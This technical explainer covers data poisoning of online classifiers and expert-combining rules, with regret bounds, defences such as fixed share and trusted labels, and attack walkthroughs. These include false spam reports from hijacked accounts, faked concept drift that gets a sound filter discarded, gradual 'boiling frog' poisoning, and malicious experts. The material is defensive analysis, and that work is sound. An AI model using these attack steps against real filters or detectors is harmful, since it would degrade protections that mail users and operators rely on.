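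Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, calculate how many planted examples an attacker needs. They study logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, and an operator who rejects every example above a size limit R. The attacker can bring the classifier within a distance ε of any chosen target weights by planting about

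C × ln(λ/ε)

examples at the end of the stream. Here λ is the length of the target weight vector, and C depends on R and the learning rate. Getting ten times closer to the target therefore always costs the same number of extra examples. When R is small, C is roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × R), so this attack may need about 1,000 times as many examples against a learner whose rate is 1,000 times lower.

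In a live stream, clean examples keep pulling the weights back after an attacker shifts them. Wang and colleagues describe two tasks in which the attacker plants one example for every ten clean ones. In the easy task, each example has a single feature, either +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The learner can get the whole rule from any one clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.

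In the hard task there are 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, with a probability above 99%. This is because each weight is corrected only about once every 10,000 clean examples. In that time the attacker plants about 1,000 examples, each of which can push all 10,000 weights slightly the wrong way. When a spam filter learns rare words, it is probably closer to the hard task.

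Wang and colleagues also tested filters on real data with 10% of the stream poisoned. The most effective was the Slab defence, which finds the average example of each class in a clean data set and draws a line through the two averages. It rejects an example that lies too far from its own class's average along that line. In tests on the final classifier, the defence could stop the attacks while admitting 70% to 80% of clean examples. But the averages come from a fixed data set, so the filter may reject genuine examples once the data has drifted.

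### Mixing a fast and a slow learner

A slow learner takes longer to poison, and a fast one follows real changes sooner. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, run one of each and mix their outputs. Their experts are two logistic regressions, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001. For a new item x, the combined output is

f(x) = λ × f_fast(x) + (1 − λ) × f_slow(x),

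where f_fast and f_slow are the probabilities that the two learners give to each class, and λ is now the weight of the fast learner. The combining rule adjusts λ by gradient descent:

**new λ = λ − α × (slope of the validation loss as λ increases).**

The validation loss is the combination's loss on a separate set of labelled examples, and α is a step size. If more weight on the fast learner would increase this loss, the slope is positive and λ falls.

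For example, suppose λ is 0.92, and on one validation image the fast learner gives the correct digit a probability of 0.3 and the slow one gives it 0.9. Their combined probability is 0.92 × 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.9, or about 0.35. The slope of the log loss in λ is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.35, or about 1.7, so a step size of 0.1 would reduce λ to about 0.75. In practice, the rule uses the slope over the whole validation set.

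Collinge and colleagues keep λ between 0.08 and 0.92 so that neither learner loses all its weight and the combination can respond when conditions change. This also leaves the poisoned learner with some influence. Even at λ = 0.08, a fast learner that puts all its probability on the wrong digit can outweigh the slow one, but only if the slow one's probability for the correct digit is less than about 9 percentage points above its probability for the wrong one.

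Collinge and colleagues tested the combination on the MNIST digits. They trained it on 10,000 clean examples, then gave it a stream in which the attacker supplied 17% of the examples and aimed to raise the overall error rate. λ was 0.92 before the attack and gradually fell to 0.08 during it, so the slow learner dominated. Once the fast learner had recovered, λ returned to 0.92. The researchers conclude that the combination reduced the impact of the attack and recovered faster afterwards.

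The test covers a temporary attack on otherwise unchanging data, so it doesn't show how the combination handles real drift. A long enough attack would also poison the slow learner.

Collinge and colleagues also tested a simpler defence on a single learner, which skips any training example whose label the current classifier gives a probability below 10%. An attack with 10% poisoned examples had raised the error rate for telling 6s from 9s from 12% to 25%, and the defence removed this effect entirely. But it may also skip the first examples of a real change, and a higher threshold would skip more of them. An attacker can also use subtler examples that stay above the threshold.

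### What the clean validation examples contribute

The weight moved in the right direction because Collinge and colleagues calculated the validation loss on 200 clean examples that the attacker could not alter. They mention, but did not test, using the most recent training examples instead. Those examples would include the poison, and the fast learner adapts to the poison first.

Suppose the latest 1,000 training examples include 170 poisoned ones. The fast learner agrees with 90% of the poisoned labels and 80% of the clean ones, which gives it 817 apparently correct answers. The slow learner agrees with 10% of the poisoned labels and 90% of the clean ones, for a total of 764. A rule based on these scores would favour the fast learner, although it makes twice as many errors on clean data. The regret bound would not help, because it relies on the same labels.

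A clean set also becomes outdated. If a company checked its 200 messages before the staff tired of a newsletter, the newsletter is still labelled legitimate. A fast filter that learns the new preference then gets a worse score, and the combining rule shifts weight to the slow filter as if an attack were under way. The company could have someone check 50 new messages a week and keep the latest 200, so that the labels would lag behind the staff's preferences by at most about a month.

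Two hundred examples are also too few to detect small amounts of damage, because an error rate near 10% measured on them has a standard error of about two percentage points. A focused attack on a single message may not affect the validation loss.

### Fixed share and the cost of changing experts

Hedge, the combining rule described earlier, competes only with the best single expert over the whole period. When the best expert changes over time, an operator can use fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook version, the learner does the following after each label arrives:

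1. It applies the Hedge update, with discount factor b.
2. It takes a small share a of the total weight and divides it equally among all N experts.

If v_i is expert i's weight after the first step and V is the total of these weights, the new weight is

**w_i = (1 − a) × v_i + a × V/N.**

So no expert's share of the total can fall below a/N. This minimum has the same purpose as the lower limit of 0.08 on λ, but fixed share works for any number of experts and has a regret bound.

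The bound compares the learner with the best schedule, meaning a plan that follows one expert for a while, then another, and so on. Fixed share gives the same expected loss as running Hedge on every possible schedule at once, with unequal starting weights. A schedule that changes expert k times in T rounds has a starting weight of at least

(1/N) × (a/N)^k × (1 − a)^(T − 1 − k).

The factor 1/N is for the first expert, each change contributes a/N, and each round without a change contributes at least 1 − a. Hedge's bound for an expert with starting weight w uses ln(1/w) in place of ln N. With the discount b tuned to match, the learner's expected errors exceed those of the best schedule with k changes by at most

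**√((T/2) × [(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/a) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − a))]).**

With 10 experts, 10,000 messages and five changes, the best value of a is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. With that value, the three terms in the square brackets are about 13.8, 38.0 and 5.0, which gives an allowance of about 533 errors. The first term comes from not knowing which experts to follow, and the other two, which together are about three times as large, come from not knowing when to change. The table gives the allowance for other numbers of changes.

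| Changes of expert in the best schedule | Extra errors allowed over 10,000 messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 107 |
| 1 | 272 |
| 5 | 533 |
| 20 | 981 |
| 100 | 1,991 |

The allowance rises with the number of changes, but the schedule may make far fewer errors than any single expert. In the earlier example of two filters that fail on opposite halves of 10,000 messages, Hedge's bound was about 5,107 errors. The schedule that switches once makes no errors, so if fixed share is tuned for one change, its expected number of errors is at most about 272.

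The operator has to guess the number of changes in advance. If the guess is five, b is about 0.81, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 19%, compared with 4% under the tuned Hedge rule. An expert with the minimum weight can overtake the leader once the leader has made about 46 more errors.

Fast switching can also help an attacker. If a spammer finds 46 messages that the leading filter gets wrong and a weaker filter gets right, sending them may be enough to put the weaker filter in the lead. The spammer can then send spam that the weaker filter misses. This works even if every scoring label is correct.

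### Poisoned instances and poisoned concepts

Many systems use a drift detector to decide when to replace a classifier. The detector monitors a measure such as the classifier's error rate. At the first warning, the system starts training a new classifier on recent examples, and if the change continues, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who can fake drift may therefore get the system to discard a good classifier for one trained on the attacker's data.

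*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes between poisoned instances and poisoned concepts. Poisoned instances are separate corrupted examples, such as ordinary messages with the wrong labels. They don't usually cause a false drift alarm, but they can slow the response to a real change. A poisoned concept consists of many examples that form a consistent pattern. For instance, an attacker with several hijacked staff accounts might report 250 similar invoices as spam. Filters for unusual examples tend to miss these because each one resembles many others. A poisoned concept can cause a false alarm or, if it contradicts a real change, prevent the classifier from adapting.

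Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to resist both. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each example and its label and then reconstructs them. A rise in the reconstruction error suggests that the data have changed. The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 examples, calculates its trend, and tests whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it does not, the detector signals drift.

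Two additions are meant to protect the detector from poisoned data. One limits how much extreme examples can change the network during training. The other models noise in each input feature and switches off features that appear corrupted.

They compared this detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams of between one million and 9.6 million examples. They poisoned instances by changing 5% to 25% of the labels at random, and poisoned concepts by inserting 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. The inserted patterns did more damage than the changed labels, even though they made up at most about 2.5% of any stream. With enough of them, the classifier was less accurate than random guessing with any of the five existing detectors.

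The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks. The size of its advantage is hard to interpret because the paper treats higher robustness scores as better, but its formula measures the share of performance lost. On a stream of network intrusion data with poisoned concepts, the detector scored 0.26 without the two additions and 0.72 with both. Limiting extreme examples helped more against poisoned instances, and the noise model helped more against poisoned concepts.

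These attacks were not designed to defeat the new detector, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect real drift to grow over time, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the stream. An attacker who can keep up a faked concept for months does not match this expectation.

### How a faked concept removes a sound expert

An ensemble that adds and removes experts can lose a good one to faked drift. Kolter and Maloof's Dynamic Weighted Majority is a well-known ensemble of this kind. It trains every expert on every new example and takes a weighted vote. At regular intervals, for example every 50th message, it checks whether to add or remove experts.

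1. It halves the weight of each expert that was wrong on that message.
2. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
3. It removes any expert whose weight is below 0.01.
4. If the combined vote was wrong, it adds a new, untrained expert with weight 1.

Suppose the ensemble has one sound filter, trained on 5,000 messages, and an attacker starts a faked concept that the filter gets wrong. At the first check, the filter's weight falls to 0.5 and returns to 1 after rescaling. Because the vote was wrong, the ensemble adds a new expert, which trains first on data from the attack. If the new expert learns the faked concept before the next check, it is right at each later check while the old filter is wrong. After seven more checks, the old filter's weight is 1/128, or about 0.008, and the ensemble removes it.

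The process takes eight checks, or about 400 messages. When the attack ends, the remaining expert has been trained only on the faked concept, so the ensemble has to relearn what the old filter had learned. An attacker who supplies only part of the stream would find this harder, because the new expert must also do well on the real messages used in the checks.

Under fixed share, the old filter would keep a small weight and could regain the largest weight after the attack. Dynamic Weighted Majority removes experts to save memory and computing time, but an operator could store a copy of each removed expert. Testing an expert on recent, trusted examples before removing it would also help.

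### Ensembles and drift alarms in an October 2026 study

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five online classifiers, two single decision trees and three ensembles of trees, on network traffic from internet-connected devices. They flipped the labels of some or all of the training examples. Their defence was adversarial training, which here means adding a copy of each training example altered by the same kind of attack. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

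| Classifier | No defence, 0% flipped | No defence, 40% flipped | Defence, 0% flipped | Defence, 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree (single) | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (single) | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 70.3% |
| Leveraging Bagging (ensemble) | 89.8% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| Streaming Random Patches (ensemble) | 93.6% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 90.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest (ensemble) | 94.2% | 83.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% |

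All three ensembles lost accuracy when 40% of the labels were flipped. The single trees seemed unaffected, but their accuracy, precision and recall are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every item the more common of the two labels. That label is still the more common one after 40% of the labels are flipped, so such a classifier would not change. The trees' results are therefore weak evidence about how to resist poisoning.

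The defence severely reduced the accuracy of four of the five classifiers when there was no attack. Its best result, 90.6% with every label flipped, probably occurred because flipping a flipped label restores the correct one when there are only two classes. The defence therefore added a correctly labelled copy of each poisoned example. An operator could not rely on this without knowing that an attack was under way.

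Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned examples. None did when they flipped labels. When they added noise to the features of 40% of the examples, one of the 24 alarms for Leveraging Bagging did. But even when they flipped every label, none of the ten alarms for Leveraging Bagging coincided with a poisoned example, though all ten would have if every example in the monitored stream had been poisoned. They may therefore have recorded the alarms on different data, in which case the counts do not show whether drift alarms can reveal poisoning.

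### Attacking a classifier together with its drift detector

A drift detector can also send unusual items to a human analyst. An attacker then has to make the classifier label malware benign and keep the detector from selecting it for inspection. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both parts together. In most tests, the analyst inspected the 500 most unusual programs each month, about 8% of the Windows programs in one data set and 12% of the Android apps in the other.

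The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models, then used those models to design a single set of changes that could be added to any malicious program without breaking it. Against the Windows classifier alone, small changes succeeded about 78% of the time, and the largest changes succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker used a substitute classifier.

Larger changes could reduce the attacker's success against the classifier combined with a detector called CADE. CADE compresses each program's features and measures how far the result is from the average of each class. A large change can move a program well into the region the classifier labels benign, but so far from ordinary benign programs that CADE selects it for inspection.

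The result was different for Transcendent, a detector that measures how typical a program is by its distance from a boundary between malicious and benign programs. A program far on the benign side of the boundary looks typical, so larger changes could help the attacker. Attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the internal features of an ordinary classifier than when it used a compression model like CADE's. This suggests that a drift detector adds more protection if it represents the data differently from the classifier.

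In the poisoning tests, the attacker added the same changes to benign programs and submitted them with correct labels. The operator retrained on the programs that the drift detector scored as most unusual, so the detector helped select the poisoned programs for training. One hundred of them, less than 0.5% of the Windows training set, were enough for a 100% success rate against the classifier alone.

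Adding more planted programs sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and detector together. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the compression model, which has to keep the planted programs distinct to reconstruct them. The space near the average benign program has little room for them, so the model places programs with the attacker's changes farther away, where the detector is more likely to flag them. An attacker who tested only against a classifier would not discover this effect.

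### Gradual poisoning and long memories

An attacker can also avoid sudden changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes "boiling frog" poisoning of a detector that looks for unusual volumes of traffic across a network. The attacker adds traffic along the route of a planned attack, so the detector learns to treat large variations there as normal. A later flood of traffic, meant to overwhelm a target on that route, is less likely to raise an alert.

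The attacker starts with a small amount of extra traffic and increases it every week. Huang and colleagues tested weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to do so but were harder to notice. The extra traffic grows tenfold in about 17 weeks at 15% a week, but takes more than four years to do so at 1%.

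Keeping all past data slows this kind of attack. Suppose a detector accepts any measurement within a distance r of the average of its training data, and the attacker always plants measurements at the edge of that range. If the detector has 10,000 measurements and keeps them all, the first planted one moves the average by about r/10,000, but each later one moves it slightly less. After k planted measurements, the average has moved by about

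r × ln((10,000 + k)/10,000).

The attacker needs about 191,000 measurements to move the detector's average by 3r, but only 30,000 if the detector instead moves its average by a fixed 1/10,000 of the distance to each new measurement. Both figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Genuine measurements would slow the attack.

The detector that keeps all its past measurements is also slower to follow a real change. If genuine measurements move to a new level that it still accepts, its average needs 90,000 new measurements to move 90% of the way there, compared with about 23,000 for the detector with a fixed step. Once it has a million past measurements, it needs nine million new ones, which makes it very hard to poison gradually but also means it hardly learns from new data.

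A fast and a slow learner together avoid some of this trade-off, but gradual poisoning may affect both before their outputs differ much. A fixed set of trusted examples can help by revealing damage that has built up over months. An operator who compares each week's detector only with the previous week's may never notice extra traffic growing by 5% a week, even though it reaches 2.7 times its original amount after 20 weeks. Real drift can also worsen results on old trusted examples, so someone still has to inspect recent data to find the cause.

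## Poisoned labels that corrupt the experts' scores

A combining rule sets the experts' weights from the scoring labels, so an attacker who falsifies those labels can change the weights without altering any expert. Many mail services get labels from users, and spammers can open accounts too. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

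Gmail combines a reputation system, a linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods. Bursztein treats the false reports as an attack on what the classifier learns, and does not say whether Gmail also uses reports to weight its classifiers. In a system that weights its classifiers this way, false reports would also corrupt the experts' scores.

### How false reports shift the weights

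Suppose a sound filter misclassifies 3% of a company's mail and a weaker one misclassifies 6%. After 5,000 messages, the sound filter has made 150 fewer errors and has most of the weight. A spammer has learned to get past the weaker filter, making it a captured expert. The spammer sends messages that the sound filter blocks and the captured one passes, then uses hijacked staff accounts to report them as "not spam". Each report counts as an error for the sound filter and a correct answer for the captured one.

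After 150 such reports, the two filters have equal weights. If the discount is tuned for 10 experts and 10,000 messages, the captured filter has ten times the weight of the sound one after another 54 reports. Under fixed share tuned for five changes of expert, the captured filter outweighs the sound one after about 46 reports.

The spammer has to choose messages on which the two filters disagree. When they agree, a false label multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights doesn't change. The filters disagree on at most 9% of ordinary mail, so 1,000 false labels on random messages would reach at most about 90 disagreements.

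### What C false labels cost

The regret bound still holds under this attack, but it applies to the scored losses instead of the true ones. Let C be the number of rounds with a false scoring label, m the number of errors the best expert makes against the true labels, and R the regret that the bound allows. The effect of the false labels follows in three steps.

1. Each false label adds at most one error to the best expert's score, so its scored loss is at most m + C.
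2. The learner's scored loss is therefore at most m + C + R.
3. Each false label hides at most one of the learner's errors, so its true loss is at most C higher than its scored loss.

Together these give

**true loss ≤ m + R + 2C.**

With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and C = 1,000, R is about 107, so the learner makes at most about 2,107 more errors than the best expert. By falsifying 10% of the labels, the attacker may have added errors on 20% of the mail. The same argument works for fixed share, because a false label also changes the measured loss of any schedule by at most one. The learner then makes at most about 2,272 more errors than the best schedule with one change of expert.

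An attacker can come close to this limit. Suppose there are only two filters, one always right and one captured, and the spammer sends a long run of messages on which they disagree. The first 1,000 messages get false labels and the rest get correct ones. While the labels are false, the learner soon moves to the captured filter and makes about 970 errors. The captured filter then leads by 1,000 points, and it takes 1,000 correct labels to cancel that lead. The learner makes about 970 more errors during that time and about 30 afterwards. The total is about 1,970 errors, close to the two-expert bound of about 2,059, and about half of them occur after the false labels stop.

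### Experts with a steady gap

The general bound holds however the experts' performance changes. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, study a more favourable case, in which each round's losses come independently from one fixed distribution and the best expert's average loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a gap D. The attacker sees the losses and the learner's past choices, then alters the losses that the learner observes. C is now the largest change to any expert's loss in each round, summed over all rounds, and a false label adds at most 1 to it.

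Amir and colleagues measure regret using the average losses *before* the corruption. This is the right measure for false reports, because the staff still receive the spam however it is labelled.

Their simplest theorem is for an operator who knows D and sets the discount to b = e^(−D/2). Let S be the expected number of rounds in which the learner follows some expert other than the best. A standard bound for multiplicative weights with b = e^(−h) limits the scored regret to

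(ln N)/h + hS.

Every round counted in S costs at least D on average, so S is at most the true regret divided by D. With h = D/2, the second term is then at most half the true regret. Adding 2C to get from scored to true losses gives

true regret ≤ (2 ln N)/D + (true regret)/2 + 2C,

and therefore

**true regret ≤ (4 ln N)/D + 4C.**

The number of rounds does not appear. Once the learner has found the best expert, it hardly loses anything more.

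The main theorem removes the need to know D. The learner uses h = √(ln N / t) in round t, and the regret is still of the order of (ln N)/D + C. The omitted constants are large: working through the proof gives about 1,744 (ln N)/D + 32C, or about 72,000 errors for 10 experts, D = 0.1 and C = 1,000. The theorem shows how regret grows, but it is not a useful forecast for a filter that handles 10,000 messages.

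No learner can avoid additional loss proportional to C under this measure. Suppose one of two experts, chosen at random, is always right and the other is always wrong. If the attacker sets both observed losses to zero for the first C rounds, the learner can't tell which expert is right and makes C/2 errors on average in those rounds.

Amir and colleagues also found that a small change to the rule makes it much weaker. As h shrinks, the learner can multiply each expert's total past loss by the current h, or multiply each loss by the h from the round in which it occurred. The second version, a form of online mirror descent, permanently gives early losses more weight. Suppose D is 0.1, h falls as 1/√t, and an attacker completely reverses the scores of two experts for the first 100 rounds. The first version needs about 1,000 further rounds to bring the experts level again, and the second needs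 about 10,500. In simulations with two experts, the mirror-descent version did better than the other when there was no attack, but much worse when early losses were corrupted.

### Losses counted after the corruption

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves a bound that grows only with the square root of C, but he counts losses *after* the corruption. He considers this suitable when the attack corrupts the experts' predictions, for instance if a spammer makes the best filter fail on real messages that then get correct labels. He considers losses before the corruption more appropriate when the attack affects only what the learner observes.

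Ito does not need independent losses from a fixed distribution. He requires only that, for some expert,

scored regret ≥ D × S − C,

where S is the expected number of rounds in which the learner follows anyone else. In words, following other experts has to cost about D per round, apart from a total shortfall of C.

The proof compares this with an upper limit. For one version of Hedge, which adjusts its discount to how much the experts' losses differ, the scored regret is at most about 4√(S ln N). If S were very large, D × S − C would exceed that limit, so S can be at most of the order of C/D + (ln N)/D². Putting this back into the upper limit gives a regret of the order of

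**(ln N)/D + √(C (ln N)/D).**

The Hedge rule with a steadily falling h, which Amir and colleagues also analysed, achieves the same order with larger constants.

Ito's lower bound matches the upper bound, unless the general limit of order √(T ln N) is smaller. In his construction, the attacker shrinks the gap between the best expert and the others without ever making that expert look worse than the rest, so the learner needs far more evidence to find it. With 10 experts, D = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the gap falls from 10 percentage points to about 1.5 for the first 10,000 rounds.

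Ito notes that the two measures of regret differ by at most 2C, so his bound implies a bound of order (ln N)/D + C on regret under the true losses. This matches the bound of Amir and colleagues. It does not show that false reports add only √C to that regret.

The table compares the bounds for 10 experts and D = 0.1. For Amir and colleagues, it uses the version with a known gap, and for Ito, the version of Hedge in the proof above. Each false label counts as 2 units of Ito's C, because it can turn an expert's lead of one into a deficit of one.

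| Messages | False labels | True losses, general bound | True losses, Amir and colleagues | Scored losses, general bound | Scored losses, Ito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,107 | 4,092 | 107 | 1,235 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,273 | 492 | 1,073 | 651 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,393 | 4,092 | 3,393 | 1,235 |

For 10,000 messages, the general bound is better on both measures. The sharper results help only over long periods with few false labels, when the √T term would otherwise dominate.

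### Larger losses and recent work on unknown budgets

So far every loss has been between 0 and 1. An operator who counts losses in money may have no such limit, since blocking one contract can cost more than a year of spam. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume only that the average of |loss|^(1+ε) is bounded, for some ε between 0 and 1. A smaller ε allows more extreme losses.

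The algorithms' regret contains a corruption term that grows as C^(1/(1+ε)). If C rises tenfold, the term rises about 3.2 times when ε is 1 and about 4.6 times when ε is 0.5. A lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable. The algorithms do not need C as an input. One of them also does not need ε or the bound on the losses, but its regret has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of T. It is not yet known whether a better algorithm could avoid this factor.

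Shibukawa and Ito also count losses as the learner observes them. If reports were false, the operator would still have to add twice the total amount by which they misstate the losses. When losses are unbounded, a single report could misstate a loss by any amount.

Rare, very large losses can also harm a rule that discards them from its updates. Moulin and Esposito (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, designed rules for losses with a bounded second moment, the case where ε is 1. Shibukawa and Ito show that when ε is smaller, these rules can become too cautious after discarding an extreme loss. An attacker who can report very large losses might be able to exploit this.

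Not knowing C is a greater disadvantage in some related problems. For example, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that a seller who does not know C cannot guarantee regret of order C + log T with high confidence.

False labels can also do more damage to a classifier than to the rule that combines classifiers. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) study learners that update from corrupted gradients, for instance from mislabelled data. They point out that a tiny amount of corruption can give existing algorithms extremely high regret when the learner's parameters are unbounded, but not when they are bounded. The experts' weights are shares that add up to one, so the combining rule has a bounded domain. For the unbounded case, the regret of Zhang and Cutkosky's own algorithms grows as √T + k, where k measures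 the total corruption.

### Drift, late labels and an unknown C

In deployment, the gap between the error rates of the best filter and the next best is rarely steady. Suppose the best of the company's filters usually errs 10 percentage points less often than the next, but errs 10 points more often for 1,000 messages when Portuguese mail arrives from the new office. In Ito's condition, this is a shortfall of up to 0.2 per message, which adds up to 200 units to C, or up to 1,000 if the change lasts for 5,000 messages. Drift therefore affects the bound in the same way as an attack.

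The gap may also be very small. If the best filter errs on 3.0% of messages and the next on 3.2%, D is 0.002, and the first term in Amir and colleagues' bound is about 4,600 errors for 10 experts. The general bound is far better here because following the second-best filter adds few errors.

Labels also arrive late. The game assumes that each label arrives before the next message, but a user may take days to report one. If labels arrive up to 99 messages late, the operator can run 100 copies of Hedge and give each copy every hundredth message, so that a copy always has its last label before its next turn. Because each copy learns separately, the total regret allowance over 10,000 messages rises from about 107 to 1,073. Late labels may also favour the attacker, who can file false reports within seconds, before honest users have opened their messages.

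The learner can run without knowing C, but the operator doesn't know it either and needs it to work out how strong the guarantee is. One way to limit C is to cap how many labels each account can contribute, which Bursztein recommends for training data. If the company counts at most five reports per account, an attacker with 100 accounts can falsify at most 500. But Bursztein also notes that rate limits have fed a black market in accounts, so a cap makes false labels more expensive but doesn't limit their total number, since an attacker can buy more accounts.

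### What a few trusted labels buy

The company can also pay staff to check some messages themselves, and score the experts only on those. Suppose it selects each of T messages at random, with a probability that gives n checked messages on average, and runs Hedge on the checked ones alone. The expected regret on them is at most √((n/2) ln N). Because the selection is random, the checked messages contain on average a fraction n/T of the total regret. Dividing by this fraction gives

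**regret ≤ T × √(ln N / (2n)).**

False reports do not appear in this bound at all. The table gives its value for 10 experts and 10,000 messages.

| Messages checked | Extra errors allowed |
|---|---|
| 26 | 2,104 |
| 200 | 759 |
| 1,000 | 339 |
| 5,000 | 152 |
| 10,000 | 107 |

Twenty-six trusted labels give about the same guarantee as 10,000 reports of which 1,000 are false. One thousand trusted labels give a better guarantee than the 10,000 reports if more than about 116 of the reports are false. At 30 seconds per check, obtaining those 1,000 labels would take a little over eight hours.

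The attacker must not be able to predict which messages the staff will check. The staff must also draw them from all incoming mail, including blocked messages, not just from reported messages.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds on regret when the number of labels is fixed. They also showed that average regret can approach zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives lower bounds that likewise fall with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the regret requires four times as many labels. The same relation appears in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), where the experts are language models.

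Choosing adaptively which messages to label may reduce the work. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the method in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) had nearly the same regret as a learner that collected every label, but used far fewer labels. An attacker might be able to exploit such a method by learning which messages it tends to skip.

A small trusted set limits how quickly the weights can safely move. If the company checks 50 messages a week and poisoning raises one filter's error rate to 36% while another stays at 6%, it takes about 15 checks, or two days, to distinguish the difference from chance (twice its standard error). If the rates are 6% and 3%, it takes about 400 checks, or eight weeks. With a larger penalty per error, a few unlucky checks could demote a sound filter.

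The company can still use the unchecked reports to train the filters, because false reports would then affect what the filters learn but not how the combining rule scores the filters. It can also use trusted labels to estimate C. If staff check 200 random reports and find 20 false, about 1,000 of 10,000 reports are probably false, with a plausible range of 600 to 1,400.

Bursztein also recommends using trusted labels as a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label accurately before it goes into production. He suggests running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed. An operator could apply both tests to the weights, and hold back any large shift that the reports support but the trusted labels do not.

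## Malicious experts, alone and in collusion

An attacker who cannot falsify the scoring labels may still be able to supply some of the advice. A spammer might bribe an outside vendor that sells spam verdicts to a company, or register as an expert if the company lets any user do so. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, cite the news site Digg, where people could pay a group of users to rate their articles highly.

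### One honest expert and one malicious expert

*Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice* (Truong and Kiyavash, 2013) models a learner with one expert that deliberately gives wrong advice. Two later papers analyse a version with two experts, in which the learner uses multiplicative weights: *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) and *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020).

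The honest expert is right about each message with probability μ, independently of the past. The malicious expert knows μ and the correct label of the current message, but not whether the honest expert will be wrong about it. The malicious expert "tells the truth" when it predicts the correct label and "lies" when it predicts the opposite.

The learner takes a weighted average of the two predictions, coded as 0 for legitimate and 1 for spam. Its loss is the distance between this average and the correct label, which equals the share of the weight on the wrong experts. This is also the expected loss under Hedge.

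Suppose the two experts start with equal weights, each error halves an expert's weight, and the honest expert is wrong only on the third of four messages. The table compares a malicious expert that always lies with one that lies only on the last message. "Share" is the malicious expert's fraction of the total weight before each message.

| Message | Honest expert | Always lying: share | Always lying: loss | Lying only at the end: share | Lying only at the end: loss |
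|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total | 1 error | | 2.03 | | 1.17 |

With the honest expert alone, the learner would have had a loss of 1. A malicious expert that always lies doubles that loss, while one that builds up trust and lies only once, at the end, adds just 0.17. The second expert's correct advice on the third message helps the learner, which cancels most of the later damage.

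Each expert's share of the total weight changes only when the two experts disagree. If both are wrong, the learner loses 1 and both weights halve, so the malicious expert keeps its share despite lying. It can increase its share only by predicting correctly when the honest expert is wrong.

### Lies fixed in advance

Etesami and colleagues first consider a malicious expert that must decide before the first message when to lie. They prove that always lying is close to the best such plan. Over T messages, the honest expert makes (1 − μ)T errors on average. No fixed plan can raise the learner's expected loss above this by more than the order of √(T ln T), which becomes negligible relative to T as T grows.

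Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights is not very robust, since a crude attacker can do almost as much damage as a sophisticated one. Bayraktar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. They conclude that a malicious expert restricted to fixed plans causes no extra loss per message in the long run.

The second reading seems more useful to an operator. If each error halves an expert's weight, an expert that always lies adds 1/2 to the learner's loss the first time the honest expert is right, 1/3 the second time, then 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The total added loss never exceeds about 1.26, however many messages arrive. The crude attack is nearly as good as the best fixed plan only because neither does much damage over a long stream.

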